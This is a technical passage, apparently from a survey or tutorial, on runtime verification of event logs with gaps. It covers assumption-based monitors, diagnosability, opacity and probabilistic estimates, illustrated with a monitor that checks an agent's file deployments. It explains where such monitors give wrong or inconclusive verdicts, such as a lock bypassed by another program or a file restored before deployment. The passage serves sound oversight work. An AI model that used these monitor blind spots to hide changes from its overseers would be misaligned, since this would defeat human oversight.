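Other gaps are deliberate. Monitoring every event slows a program down, so engineers sometimes switch the monitor off for a while and record only how many events it skipped. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer, 2020) shows how to reach every verdict that such a log supports. If 1 stands for one skipped event, the log t 1 w d violates D whatever the skipped event was, because the edit w comes directly before the deployment d. The log w 1 d is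 inconclusive, because the skipped event may have been a passing test.

Their monitor works like the one for D in the previous section. It tracks every possible state and reports a violation only when all of them are violations, so it never raises a false alarm. It is also optimal, because when it reports no violation, at least one possible original contains none, and any monitor that raised an alarm on that log could be wrong. (Kushwaha and colleagues call a monitor without false alarms "complete" and one that misses no violations "sound", the reverse of the usage here.) The same method covers silent loss, where any number of events of certain kinds may be missing before each entry.

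Kushwaha and colleagues tested the method in simulation on 26 published rules for Java programs. They generated random sequences of 3 to 25 events and switched the monitor off at random.

| | Light loss | Heavy loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of switching off at each event | 10% | 30% |
| Average length of a gap | 3 events | 6 events |
| Share of events processed | 84.9% | 54.2% |
| Violations reported, by rule | 60–94% | 15–69% |
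| False alarms | none | none |

Missing log entries reduce detection much more for some rules than for others. For short sequences, detection of violations fell from 60% to 15% for a rule about modifying a map during iteration, but only from 94% to 71% for a rule about random-number generators. Kushwaha and colleagues do not establish which features of a rule explain the difference.

These figures probably overstate what a monitor would achieve on an ordinary tool-call log. The simulation gave the monitor the location of each gap and the number of events in it. The experiment also protected the events that start a new monitor. Finally, a random sequence gives a program many chances to break a rule, whereas a real agent may break it once.

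A monitor can also use a model of the system to narrow down what may be missing. *Configuration Monitor Synthesis* (Köhl, Dubslaff and Hermanns, 2024) takes this approach, with a construction that allows for lost and delayed observations.

### EDMon, a logic for faulty logs

Researchers have defined immunity and trustworthiness in several ways, and it is not obvious which definitions agree. Ferguson and colleagues propose a logic, EDMon, for stating and comparing them. Its formulas describe a moment in a run. A moment consists of the events the system has sent so far and those still to come.

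Write det φ when the events sent so far guarantee φ, whatever comes next. (The paper writes D, which here already stands for the release rule.) The three-valued verdict is true when det φ holds and false when det ¬φ holds. For an alteration μ, such as loss, ⟨μ⟩A means that A holds after some alteration of that kind to the events sent so far, and [μ]A means that A holds after every one. With these operators, "true" is a trustworthy verdict on φ if the formula

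⟨μ⟩ det φ → det φ

holds at every moment of every run. In words, if some altered version of the log guarantees φ, the original does too. Replacing φ with ¬φ gives the condition for "false". Immunity also requires the reverse direction, det φ → [μ] det φ, and the same for ¬φ.

EDMon can also reverse an alteration μ. The reverse, μ⁻, leads from a received log back to the logs the system may have sent. The formula [μ⁻] det φ is true at the received log when all of those possible originals guarantee φ, which is when a monitor that allows for faults outputs "true". The condition for a trustworthy "true" is then det φ → [μ⁻] det φ, which means that whenever a monitor that ignores faults outputs "true", one that allows for them does too.

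The result about repeated alterations has a one-line proof in this notation. Let μ* stand for any number of alterations of kind μ. If ⟨μ⟩A → A always holds, applying it repeatedly gives ⟨μ*⟩A → A. This works for any formula A, so it covers every verdict.

Another law concerns the order of alterations and new observations. ⟨obs⟩A means that A will hold after the system sends one more event. ⟨μ⟩⟨obs⟩A implies ⟨obs⟩⟨μ⟩A, but the converse fails. If the system has sent only t and is about to send w, there is nothing to swap yet, but once it sends w, reordering can turn t w into w t. A monitor that considers only how the log may be faulty now can therefore miss faults that involve the next entry.

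EDMon provides a common language for these results but not a new way to build monitors. Ferguson and colleagues do not try to give a complete set of axioms or analyze how hard it is to decide whether a formula always holds. EDMon's basic alterations also treat every kind of event alike. The language has an operator for losing an entry but none for losing only passing tests, so it cannot yet express the distinction that determines whether an alarm about D is right.

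## How assumptions about the environment restore verdicts

When the log omits x, the monitor for D can't certify any deployment, because an unlogged change may have come just before it. But the team often knows something about when such changes can happen. For example, the only scheduled job that edits the file may run at night, or the file store may block other people's changes while the agent holds a lock. A monitor that uses this knowledge has fewer possible runs to consider, so it can reach a definite verdict more often.

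Under partial observation, a verdict depends on S, the set of runs that can occur. In the deployment example, S has so far contained every sequence of events. An assumption about the environment makes S smaller. As with a better view of the run, the monitor keeps all its definite verdicts, as long as S still contains at least one run consistent with what the monitor has observed.

### Four verdicts

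*Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2019) presents a monitor that takes a model of the system as a second input. A longer journal article followed in 2022. People also rely on assumptions when they check devices whose faults they can't see. For example, a technician may check that a device has started properly by watching for a light that blinks and then turns steady, assuming that the light itself works.

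The model is an automaton whose runs are the ones the assumption allows. For a formula φ, the method combines the model with an automaton for φ, and separately with one for ¬φ. The first combination accepts the allowed runs that satisfy φ, and the second accepts the allowed runs that violate it. In each combination the monitor tracks the set of possible current states, much as Bollig's monitor tracks its belief set. The verdict depends on which of the two sets are empty:

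| Set for φ | Set for ¬φ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| not empty | empty | true under the assumption |
| empty | not empty | false under the assumption |
| not empty | not empty | inconclusive (?) |
| empty | empty | outside the model |

The fourth verdict means that no allowed run could have produced the log, so the assumption is wrong or the log is faulty. It must be separate because, when there are no consistent runs, "every consistent run satisfies φ" and "every consistent run violates φ" are both trivially true. An earlier method by Martin Leucker left the output undefined in this case.

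The monitor takes one input for each step of the model, though some inputs, such as blank entries, may show only that a step occurred. If the log erases events, the monitor must also add every state that hidden events alone can reach. The time per entry depends on the size of the model and the formula, not on the length of the log.

### A lock on the file

Now let the agent take a lock on the file. The log gains two events, a when the agent acquires the lock and r when it releases it. The lock assumption has two parts:

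- The lock starts free, and a and r alternate, beginning with a.
- x never occurs while the agent holds the lock.

Anything else may happen in any order. The rule to monitor is that the first deployment, if there is one, comes after a passing test with no change in between, which is written (¬d) W (d ∧ (¬(w ∨ x) S t)). The table shows the two sets through the log a t d a. Each entry gives the state of the lock and the file.

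| Log entry | start | a | t | d | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set for the rule | free, untested | held, untested | held, tested | held, tested | empty |
| Set for its negation | free, untested | held, untested | held, tested | empty | empty |
| Verdict | ? | ? | ? | true under the assumption | outside the model |

After the test (t), the agent could still break the rule by editing the file (x) before deploying it (d). The deployment empties the second set. No edit can have come between the test and the deployment, so the agent deployed a tested file. The final lock acquisition (a) contradicts the model, because the agent already holds the lock.

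This monitor checks only the first deployment. For later ones, Cimatti and colleagues add a reset, a signal that makes the monitor evaluate the formula from the current entry while keeping what it has inferred from earlier entries. The monitor merges its two sets, moves the merged set one step forward, and splits the result according to whether the formula can hold or fail from there. Restarting the monitor instead would erase the information that the agent holds the lock.

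Their example is the formula G ¬p, under the assumption that p occurs at most once:

| Input | not p | p | not p | not p, with reset | not p | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | ? | false | false | true | true | outside the model |

After the reset the verdict is "true", because the monitor retains the information that the one permitted p has already occurred. If every entry comes with a reset and the formula refers only to the present and the past, the monitor gives a verdict for each event. For d → (¬(w ∨ x) S t), which is D without its "always", it gives a separate verdict for each deployment.

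| Log | Did the deployment meet its condition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| t d | ? | The lock was free throughout. |
| a t d | yes | No x can have followed the test. |
| t a d | ? | An x may have come before the agent acquired the lock. |
| a t r d | ? | An x may have come after the agent released it. |
| a t w d | no | The agent edited the file after the test. |

The monitor certifies a deployment if and only if the agent held the lock during the latest passing test and neither w nor r has occurred since. Taking the lock after the test is not enough, because the file may have changed in between.

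These verdicts depend on other programs respecting the lock. If a backup script writes to the file without acquiring the lock, the run a t x d violates D at its fourth step, but the log is a t d, so the monitor certifies the deployment. Without the assumption, the monitor would have correctly output ?.

"Outside the model" never appears, however long the script continues. Deleting every x from a run that breaks only the second part of the assumption produces a run that the assumption allows, with the same log. Every log from such a run therefore fits the model. A team that expects programs to bypass the lock occasionally would need a probabilistic model to estimate how often they do so.

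The certificate also depends on the log recording every release. If the log omits the r from a t r x d, the monitor again reads a t d and certifies the deployment, although every program respected the lock.

### Verdicts before the deciding event

An assumption about the environment limits what can happen later as well as what could have happened already, so a monitor can sometimes give a verdict before the event that would otherwise decide it. Monitors that do this are called predictive.

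Cimatti and colleagues demonstrate this on a model of a factory. An assembly line adds one ingredient to a bottle at position 0 and another at position 1, and every bottle at position 2 must contain both. A fault that the monitor cannot observe can make filling fail. In one run, a fault occurred at state 4. A monitor without the model reported the violation at state 10, when the bottle reached position 2. The monitor with the model reported it at state 6, before the bottle had moved to position 1, because nothing in the model can add the missing ingredient later. If a worker added it by hand, this early "false" would be wrong, and the monitor would output "outside the model" when the full bottle reached position 2.

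Cimatti and colleagues also tested 55 standard specification patterns under the assumption that a condition s becomes true at most twice. One of the patterns is G(p → F s), which no monitor can decide without an assumption. Under this assumption, once s has become true and then false twice, it cannot become true again, so the next p violates the formula. Monitors for eight previously non-monitorable patterns could now reach a definite verdict on some inputs. Cimatti and colleagues call these patterns monitorable, a weaker use of the word than the standard one. In total, monitors for 15 patterns reached verdicts earlier on some runs. For five of those patterns, this happened in more than 50 of 500 random runs, each 50 states long.

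An ordinary monitor for the implication "if the assumption holds, so does φ" can miss "false" verdicts that an assumption-based monitor gives, even when it observes every event. Both output "true" at the same moments as long as the log fits the assumption, but the ordinary monitor outputs "false" only if every continuation satisfies the assumption and violates φ. If φ is G ¬p and the assumption is "p occurs at most once", the assumption-based monitor outputs "false" at the first p. The monitor for the implication still outputs ?, because a second p would break the assumption and make the implication true.

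### Monitorability under an assumption

*Monitorability under Assumptions* (Henzinger and Saraç, 2020) studies how an assumption A affects which properties are monitorable. A may come from knowledge about the system, its environment or another monitor connected to this one. When the log records every event, a property is monitorable under A if every log that A allows has a continuation, also allowed by A, after which the remaining runs in A either all satisfy the property or all violate it. This is the standard definition with all runs and continuations restricted to A.

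A property is safe or co-safe relative to an assumption A if it meets the usual definition when only runs and continuations within A count. Henzinger and Saraç prove that any combination of such properties using "and", "or" and "not" is monitorable under A.

This can make an unmonitorable property monitorable. No log can decide G(w → F t), which requires a passing test after every edit. Now assume that a passing test comes within three steps of an edit or never comes at all:

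G(w → (F≤3 t ∨ G ¬t))

After w d d d, the assumption allows only continuations with no further test, so the verdict is "false". Every violating run in A reaches such a point, so the property is safe relative to A and therefore monitorable under A.

The three-step limit was part of the rule in an earlier section, so a late test broke the rule, but here it is part of the assumption, so a late test contradicts the model. If a test passes right after w d d d, the verdict changes from "false" to "outside the model", and the team learns that "false" was premature. But if an operator stopped the agent at "false", the late test would never run, and the team could not discover the mistake from the log.

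An assumption can also make a monitorable property non-monitorable. If the log records x, the property G(w → F t) ∧ G ¬x is monitorable, but only because an x could still make it false. If the team assumes that x never occurs, the property is no longer monitorable. The runs that the assumption allows lose no verdicts, since none of them would have received one without it. The same thing happened in the earlier example with the hidden mark h.

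### Assumptions about clock times

*Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to properties that can set time limits. Its models are timed automata, which are finite-state machines with clocks. An observation consists of a condition, a time interval and a number of occurrences. For example, it can record that exactly one *a* occurred between times 6 and 7, or that any number of events other than *a* occurred between times 0 and 7.

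In one of the paper's examples, the property requires an a within the first 10 time units and no b within the first 20. The monitor cannot observe b, but it may assume that no b occurs in the first time unit or within 10 units after an a. Each a therefore extends the period in which the monitor can rule out b. The monitor observes an a at time 0, another between 6 and 7, and a third between 15 and 16. The first a excludes b up to time 10, the second up to at least 16, and the third up to at least 25. These periods overlap, so the monitor can output "true" at time 16, even though it does not know exactly when the later a's occurred.

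The paper ranks ? as the least specific verdict, "true" and "false" as more specific, and "outside the model" as the most specific. It proves that stronger assumptions and more precise observations never make a verdict less specific, and that a definite verdict can later change only to "outside the model". A more specific verdict is not necessarily correct, because an assumption that excludes the actual run can also turn ? into "true".

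In the first experiment, the system produces ten events in sequence, each 50 to 100 time units after the one before. The property requires that whenever the first event occurs, the tenth follows within 675 units. If the ninth event comes 560 units after the first, the tenth must come by 660, so the monitor with the assumption can already output "true". A monitor without the assumption can only report violations. It can never output "true", because the first event might occur again and the tenth might not follow in time. The researchers generated 1,000 random runs and counted how many had a verdict after each event:

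| Runs with a definite verdict after | event 6 | event 7 | event 8 | event 9 | event 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| without the assumption | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 490 |
| with the assumption | 1 | 33 | 204 | 522 | 1,000 |

The second experiment concerned a fault that the monitor cannot observe. A task on a conveyor belt normally takes 8 to 10 time units, but only 7 to 9 after a permanent fault. The monitor observes when the belt starts, stops and moves, each to within a window of 2 units, and checks that no fault ever occurs. A single task may not be enough to detect the fault, because its possible durations fit both a healthy belt and a faulty one. Over several tasks, the observed times can become inconsistent with a healthy belt. Across 1,000 simulated runs of a faulty belt, the monitor detected the fault after two observations in 93 runs, and the slowest detection took 77 observations. Without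 the model of the belt's timing, the monitor could not have reached any verdict about the fault.

Both experiments used runs generated from the assumption itself, as did the tests on the 55 patterns. The results therefore show how much a correct assumption helps, but not how often an incorrect one would cause a wrong verdict.

Larger models also take longer to process. In a third experiment, jobs competed for two resources, and the monitor checked whether all of them finished on time. With two jobs, the model had 14 locations and the slowest verdict took 0.1 milliseconds. With nine jobs, it had 14,336 locations and the slowest verdict took about 1.3 seconds.

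A team may also be unable to determine in advance whether a timed property is monitorable. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (Grosen, Kauffman et al., 2025) proves that no algorithm can decide this for nondeterministic timed Büchi automata. An algorithm can decide it for one deterministic kind of timed automaton, and can also calculate bounds on how many events and how much time must pass before the monitor may give an informative verdict.

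### Unknown values

A log may also record that a measurement took place but not its exact value. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) represents each unknown value as a variable and computes with it. It adds assumptions as further equations and inequalities, and a solver checks which verdicts remain possible.

In one example, a monitor adds up a processor's load over the last three steps and checks that the total is at most 15. The first reading, u, is unknown but lies between 1 and 5. The next three are 4, 5 and 7. At step 3 the total is u + 9. At step 4 the monitor adds the new reading and subtracts the oldest, which gives u + 9 + 7 − u = 16, a violation whatever u is. A monitor that stores only ranges has a total between 10 and 14 at step 3. Adding 7 and subtracting a value between 1 and 5 then gives a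 range from 12 to 20. This monitor misses the violation because its ranges don't record that the value it subtracts is the same one it added earlier.

The named unknowns accumulate as the run continues. If two of them matter only through their sum, the monitor can replace them with a single unknown for that sum. Kallwies and colleagues prove that such simplifications can keep memory constant without losing any verdict when all values are true or false, or when the specification uses only linear equations. This is not always possible when a specification combines numbers with true-or-false conditions such as comparisons. In those cases, their prototype stores ranges for some quantities, so its verdicts remain correct but some may be inconclusive.

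They tested the method on recorded data from two cases:

- **Car emissions.** The monitor checked whether two real test drives were valid. With 20% of the readings known only to within 7%, it still reached the correct answer for both, but so did the method that uses only ranges. When some readings were missing altogether, neither method reached a verdict without assumptions. With the assumption that quantities such as speed and altitude change little from one reading to the next, the symbolic monitor coped with up to 4% missing readings. The range method cannot use such an assumption.
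- **Heartbeats.** The recording had 2,700 readings and 14 heartbeats. With 20% of the readings known only to within 20%, the symbolic monitor found the heartbeats perfectly. The range method reported many false peaks with only 5% of the readings uncertain. After a burst of missing readings it never recovered, whereas the symbolic monitor was uncertain only around the burst.

The symbolic monitor took on average 25 milliseconds per reading for the emissions data and 97 for the heartbeats.

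In the heartbeat test, the monitor also used the assumption that beats are at least about half a second apart, which let it identify a heartbeat immediately after a burst of missing readings. But a heart that beats more than about 120 times a minute breaks this assumption. Complete readings would reveal the contradiction, but during a burst of missing readings the monitor would conclude that the extra beat had not happened, even though a rapid heartbeat may be what a doctor is looking for.

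### Which assumptions the log can test

A log can contradict an assumption only if no allowed run could have produced that log. This gives a simple test for the deployment example, where the log omits x:

| Assumption | A log that contradicts it |
|---|---|
| The agent acquires and releases the lock in turn. | a a |
| A passing test comes within three steps of an edit or never. | w d d d t |
| Nothing unlogged changes the file while the agent holds the lock. | none, because x leaves no entry |
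| At most one unlogged change ever occurs. | none, for the same reason |
| Whenever the agent acquires the lock, it eventually releases it. | none, because the release could still come |

Even a complete log cannot contradict the last assumption. Under this assumption, a monitor for F r ("the agent eventually releases the lock") outputs "true" as soon as the agent acquires the lock. If the agent then crashes without releasing the lock, the verdict is wrong, but no finite log can reveal the error.

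To test a model by itself, a team can monitor the formula "true". Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta point out that such a monitor can output only "true" or "outside the model". "True" means that the log fits the model, but the model may still be wrong. "Outside the model" does not identify the fault. For example, the log `a a` may mean that the lock service granted the lock twice, or that a release is missing from the log.

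Some verdicts from an assumption-based monitor don't depend on the assumption. For example, the log a t w d violates D whether or not other programs respect the lock. A team can find the verdicts that do depend on the assumption by running a second monitor without it. If both monitors output "false", the assumption isn't needed. If the monitor with the assumption outputs "yes" and the other outputs ?, the team should report that the deployment was in order provided that nothing changed the file while the agent held the lock.

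Evidence for that condition has to come from outside the log. Some locks are only a convention, so a program can write to the file without acquiring the lock. If the file store blocks writes made without the lock, its configuration supports the assumption in a way that no number of logs like a t d can.

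## Detecting a hidden change after it has happened

A lock prevents hidden changes. A monitor can also detect a hidden change afterwards if it affects something the log records. *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems* (Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis, 2018) describes how engineers met this problem in heating systems. A valve can stick open, and no sensor reports this directly. The system the engineers modelled had sensors only for the flow through the heating coil and the pressure at the pump. Technicians could not easily reach the parts, so software had to infer the fault from these readings and a model of the system.

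In 1995, Meera Sampath and colleagues defined when such an inference always succeeds. A hidden event f is diagnosable if there is a number n such that, once n further events have followed f, every possible run with the same log also contains f. The same n must work for every run in which f occurs and every way that run can continue.

### Diagnosability as knowledge

With the knowledge operator K, bounded diagnosability is the formula

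G(f → Xⁿ K O f)

where Xⁿ means "n steps later". Whenever f occurs, the observer knows n steps later that f has occurred at some point. The "once" operator O is needed because the observer doesn't have to catch the event as it happens. Bollig also defines an unbounded version, G(f → F K O f), in which the observer must find out eventually but may take any length of time.

The bound often matters in practice. *Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components* (2015) gives the example of a power supply with a backup battery, where the alarm for a failed supply has to come before the battery runs out.

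Bollig, Függer and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past*, prove that the bounded formula holds exactly when someone could build an alarm that reads only the log, never sounds on a run without the fault, and sounds continuously from n steps after any fault. If the formula holds, an alarm that sounds whenever the observer knows of a fault meets these conditions. Once it sounds, it keeps sounding, because an observer who remembers the whole log cannot lose this knowledge. Conversely, if such an alarm sounds n steps after a fault, it would also sound on every other run with the same log. All of those runs must then contain a fault, because the alarm never sounds on a run without one, so the observer knows that a fault has occurred.

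### Four small systems

Bollig illustrates the definitions with four systems. The observer sees p (normal operation) and r (recovery) but not the error e. Each system can run without an error, in which case it shows p for ever, or it can suffer one error:

| System | What happens around the error | Log of the run with the error | When does the observer know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e occurs together with a p; one more p follows, then r for ever | p … p r r r … | two steps after the error |
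| 2 | e occurs together with a p; then p for ever | p p p p … | never |
| 3 | e occurs alone; then p for ever | p … p blank p p … | at once |
| 4 | e occurs together with a p; any number of p's follow, then r for ever | p … p r r r … | at the first r, however late |

The earlier comparison of systems 2 and 3 showed why a hidden event leaves a blank only when it has a step to itself. In system 3, the observer has to remember the blank, because every later entry looks normal.

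Systems 1 and 4 can both produce a log of a million p's. From that log, the observer of system 1 knows that no error has occurred, except perhaps in the last two steps, while the observer of system 4 can't rule out an error at any step.

Bollig proves that this holds in general. If an observer can detect every error within n steps, then on a run that is still free of errors at step k + n, she knows there was none up to step k. If some other run with the same log had an error by step k, she would know of an error on that run by step k + n. But she has the same log on the actual run, which has no error, so she can't know this.

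In the deployment example, a team could therefore certify deployments late. If every unlogged change was detected within n steps, the monitor could confirm n steps after a deployment that nothing had changed the file before the deployment, provided that nothing had changed it since. If changes were only guaranteed to be detected eventually, as in system 4, the monitor could never confirm this.

The two versions of diagnosability coincide in many models, including any with finitely many states in which every infinite path is a possible run. If the delay in such a model had no bound, an error could stay undetected for more steps than there are pairs of states, where each pair has one state from the faulty run and one from a fault-free run with the same log. Some pair would then repeat, and the two runs could go round the same loop for ever, so the observer would never detect the error. This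 argument does not apply to System 4. Its model contains such a loop, the p's after the error, but assumes that the system eventually leaves it, and no finite log can contradict that assumption.

### Why monitorability is weaker

Diagnosability requires the observer to detect the event on every run in which it occurs, whereas monitorability requires only that a definite verdict remain possible after every log.

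If f is diagnosable, the property F f ("f occurs sooner or later") is monitorable, because a definite verdict is reachable from any log. If no run consistent with the log ever contains f, the verdict is already "false". Otherwise, some consistent run contains f. On that run the observer eventually knows that f has occurred, and the verdict becomes "true".

The converse fails. In a version of system 4 where r may follow an error but need not, F e is still monitorable, because after any series of p's an r could come next and prove that an error has occurred. But if an error occurs and r never comes, the observer never detects it.

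### Searching for two matching runs

An event fails to be diagnosable if it can occur on one run while another run without it keeps producing the same log. The standard test searches for such a pair:

1. Take two copies of the model. Remove the fault from the second copy.
2. Move both copies together whenever they can produce the same log entry. If hidden events leave no entry, also let each copy make hidden moves by itself.
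3. Record whether the first copy has had the fault.
4. Look for a loop that the pair can reach after the fault and in which the first copy keeps moving.

If there is such a loop, the two runs can stay indistinguishable for arbitrarily long, so the delay has no bound. If there is no such loop, the number of pairs limits the delay.

In system 2, both copies show p forever after the error, which is a loop. In system 1, the first copy must show r two steps after the error while the second can only show p, so the pair has no further move. In system 3, the pair stops at the error itself because the second copy cannot produce a blank. In system 4, the test finds a loop, which correctly shows that no bound exists. Deciding whether the observer still eventually finds out also requires checking whether the model allows the first copy to stay in the loop forever. *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms*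 (2010) shows that fault diagnosis reduces to the emptiness check for Büchi automata, which is also used to construct LTL3 monitors.

*Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2019) notes that the test takes polynomial time, since the paired model's size is quadratic in that of the original. A model with 100 states yields at most 20,000 combinations, counting each pair of states once before the fault and once after. The original method, by Sampath and colleagues, tracked sets of possible states, and 100 states have 2^100 subsets. According to Lafortune and colleagues, two groups independently found the faster test in the early 2000s.

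Both early versions of the test assumed that the system never stops and never performs hidden events forever. Later work sometimes overlooked these conditions. In *A remark on diagnosability verification*, Zhang (2026) gives a small automaton that meets the definition of diagnosability but, by his analysis, fails a test published in 2011. The 2011 paper had suggested adding a hidden loop wherever the system stops, and Zhang shows that this can change whether the system is diagnosable. If a system stops immediately after a fault, the definition doesn't require the observer to detect it, because the n further events never occur. Once the loop is added, those events do occur, but they are hidden, so the observer has to detect the fault from a log that never grows. *Revisiting delayed strong detectability of discrete-event systems* (2019) describes a polynomial-time test that needs neither assumption.

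These conditions matter for the deployment example, where a colleague could save the file repeatedly without producing a log entry. For a log that erases hidden events, it makes more sense to count the delay in log entries than in steps.

Sometimes several observers each hold a separate log. Bollig gives an example in which an error always produces a signal one step later, but the signal goes to only one of two observers. One of them always detects the error, but neither can be relied on to detect every error. The search needs a separate fault-free copy for each observer, so its size grows exponentially with the number of observers, and Zhang points out that the general problem is PSPACE-hard. Observers that can merge their logs in the right order avoid this difficulty, because they then act as a single observer.

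### Opacity

If an event isn't diagnosable, some of its occurrences can stay hidden. Opacity requires that all of them do. For a secret event s, the formula is

G ¬K O s

If the beginning of a run contains s, some beginning without s must have the same log. Lafortune and colleagues compare this requirement to "plausible deniability".

The error in system 2 is opaque. In the modified system 4, where r may or may not follow an error, the error is neither opaque nor diagnosable, because the observer detects it on some runs but not on others.

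The formula still allows the observer to know that s has *not* occurred. This may be acceptable if s is access to a confidential file, since an observer who knows that nobody opened the file has learned little. But if s is a person's illness, its absence may be just as private. Bollig therefore also defines a two-sided version, in which the observer can never know whether s has occurred.

Deciding opacity is harder than deciding diagnosability. Two matching runs are enough to show that an event isn't diagnosable, but showing that an event isn't opaque requires a run with the event and a proof that every run without it has a different log.

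Bollig's proof that the problem is PSPACE-hard starts from a nondeterministic automaton N that reads finite strings. The proof uses a system with private runs, in which the secret occurs and any string may follow, and public runs, in which the secret does not occur and only strings that N accepts may appear. The observer learns that the secret occurred exactly when she sees a string that N rejects, so the secret is opaque if and only if N accepts every string. Deciding whether N accepts every string is PSPACE-complete. For a related notion, which hides whether the system is currently in a secret state, *On Opacity Verification for Discrete-Event Systems* (2019) proves the same complexity even for deterministic systems with only three kinds of event, one of them hidden.

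### Adding checks to the log

So far, the unlogged change x has been opaque in the deployment example, because nothing in the log depends on it. Now let the agent call a tool that compares the file with a copy saved at the latest passing test. The log gains two kinds of entry:

- c0: the file matches the tested version
- c1: the file differs from the tested version

Assume that the comparison is always right and that every w and x really alters the contents. (A check that sometimes errs can only make a change more or less probable.) The table shows what a monitor can conclude about unlogged changes and about D, which requires a passing test before every deployment with no change in between:

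| Log | Has an unlogged change occurred? | Did the deployment meet D's condition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| t c1 d | yes | no | Only an x after the test can explain the difference. |
| t c0 d | ? | ? | The run may have been t x x c0 d, where the second x undid the first, or t c0 x d. |
| t c0 d c1 | yes | ? | The x may have come before or after the deployment. |
| t w c1 d | ? | no | The logged edit is enough to explain the difference. |
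| t w c0 d | yes | no | The edit altered the file, so an x must have restored it. |

A mismatch with no logged edit since the test therefore proves an unlogged change, but a match right before a deployment doesn't certify it.

With checks, x is no longer opaque, but it is still not diagnosable. If a colleague saves a draft over the file and restores the old version before the next check, every later check gives the same result as if she had done nothing. Lafortune and colleagues mention research on repairable faults, where an observer would ideally detect each fault before it is repaired. A change to a tested file meets this requirement if the agent runs a check within n log entries, before anyone undoes the change and before the agent edits or tests the file again. An edit would be another possible explanation for a mismatch, and a new passing test would replace the saved copy.

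Each check uses a tool call, so a team may want to run checks only at certain points. *Fault Diagnosis with Dynamic Observers* (Cassez and Tripakis, 2010) studies observers that can switch sensors on and off during a run, and defines a cost for them. Testing whether a given observer of this kind can detect every fault still takes polynomial time, while computing the most permissive observer takes doubly exponential time with the paper's method. A sensor that registers events misses whatever happens while it is off, but a comparison of contents reads the file's current state, so it can reveal a change made long before unless someone has undone it.

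### Events and states

Feng Lin's work at Ford in the early 1990s represented a fault as a state the system is in, whereas Sampath and colleagues represented it as an event that has occurred. Bollig and colleagues give a minimal example of the difference, in which two runs look the same to the observer and end in the same state, but a hidden event has occurred on only one of them. A monitor that tracks only the system's possible states cannot distinguish these runs, so their monitor also tracks what has happened on the way to each state.

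D is a rule about events. Suppose two changes follow t, giving t x x, and the second undoes the first. The file then has the same contents as it had after t alone. A deployment would satisfy D after t but not after t x x, and comparing the file's contents can't distinguish the two cases.

The team can rewrite the rule so that it concerns a state. Let m be true at a step if a test has passed and the file now has the same contents as at the latest passing test. The content rule is

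G(d → m)

or, in words, what the agent deploys equals what was last tested. Any deployment that meets D's condition also meets this one, because contents that nobody has changed are still the same.

To make the content rule decidable, the deployment tool has to compare and deploy in one indivisible step and log the result with the deployment. If the check is a separate step, another program can still alter the file before the deployment, which puts an x between c0 and d. With a single step, the log contains the value of m for every deployment, so the monitor can answer "yes" or "no" each time. The monitor is also complete for violations, because the first deployment with a mismatch makes the verdict on the whole run "false".

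These verdicts don't require x to be diagnosable and, unlike those under the lock assumption, don't depend on how other programs behave. The team has to trust only the saved copy, the comparison and the tool that deploys the file. The tool can also refuse to deploy when the contents differ, or deploy the saved copy itself. The rule then can't be broken as long as the copy stays intact.

The two rules agree on ordinary cases but differ when someone restores the file:

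| Run | Result logged with the deployment | Is D's condition met? | Monitor's verdict on D's condition | Monitor's verdict on the content rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t d | match | yes | ? | yes |
| t x d | mismatch | no | no | no |
| t x x d, where the second x undoes the first | match | no | ? | yes |
| t w w d, where the second w undoes the first | match | no | no | yes |

The content rule does not cover what happened between the test and the deployment. This is usually harmless for a release manager, since users receive the version that passed, but it may matter to a security team. An intruder could alter the file, let a scheduled job read the altered version, and restore the original before the agent deploys. That run satisfies the content rule, although an investigator would want to know about both changes. A rule that nobody may touch the file after testing is about events, so enforcing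 it requires a record of the changes, such as the file store's history.

Under the restatement, the team must also decide what counts as the contents. If the tests passed with one version of a software library and the deployed file runs with another, the file can match the saved copy exactly and still behave differently. D has the same weakness, because its events concern only the file. To cover the library, the tool would have to compare both in the same indivisible step as the deployment, which is harder if another team can update the library at any time.

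## Estimating the chance of a violation

If a log records neither locks nor content checks, the monitor outputs ? for every deployment that follows a passing test with no logged edit in between. The output is the same whether the agent deployed a minute or a week after the test, although the file is much more likely to have changed in a week. A monitor with a probabilistic model of the environment can also estimate the chance that the deployment broke the rule.

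### The deployment example in numbers

Suppose the agent tests the file, does other work for 20 steps, and then deploys. Each step has a 1% chance of an unlogged change, x, independent of the other steps. Because x is missing from the log, the monitor can't count steps from the entries alone, so assume that each step takes one minute and the entries have timestamps. The deployment meets the condition of property D only if no change occurs in those 20 steps. The probability of that is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so the chance of a violation is about 18%.

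Suppose the agent compares the file with the tested copy in the same indivisible step as the deployment. The comparison flags 90% of changed files and never flags an unchanged one. Out of 1,000 such deployments, about 818 involve an unchanged file and 182 a changed one. The comparison flags about 164 of the changed files and misses 18. It therefore flags nothing in 836 deployments, and the file had changed in 18 of those, or about 2.2%.

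| | 1% chance of a change per step | 5% chance of a change per step |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment complies, no check | 82% | 36% |
| Violation, no check | 18% | 64% |
| Violation, after a clean check | 2.2% | 15% |

If the true rate is 5% and the team believes it is 1%, the estimated chance of a violation is too low by a factor of about 3.5 without a check and by a factor of 7 after a clean check. The check reduces the risk at either rate, but the estimate depends even more on having the right rate.

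The risk after a clean check also depends on what "catches 90%" means. If the check has a separate 90% chance of noticing each change, it is less likely to miss a file with several changes, and the risk is 2.0% at the lower rate and 10% at the higher one.

### Hidden Markov models and gaps in the log

Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues showed in *Runtime Verification with State Estimation* (2011) how to compute such probabilities for a whole log and any property that a finite-state monitor can check. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026) counts their paper among the earliest work on partial observability in runtime verification.

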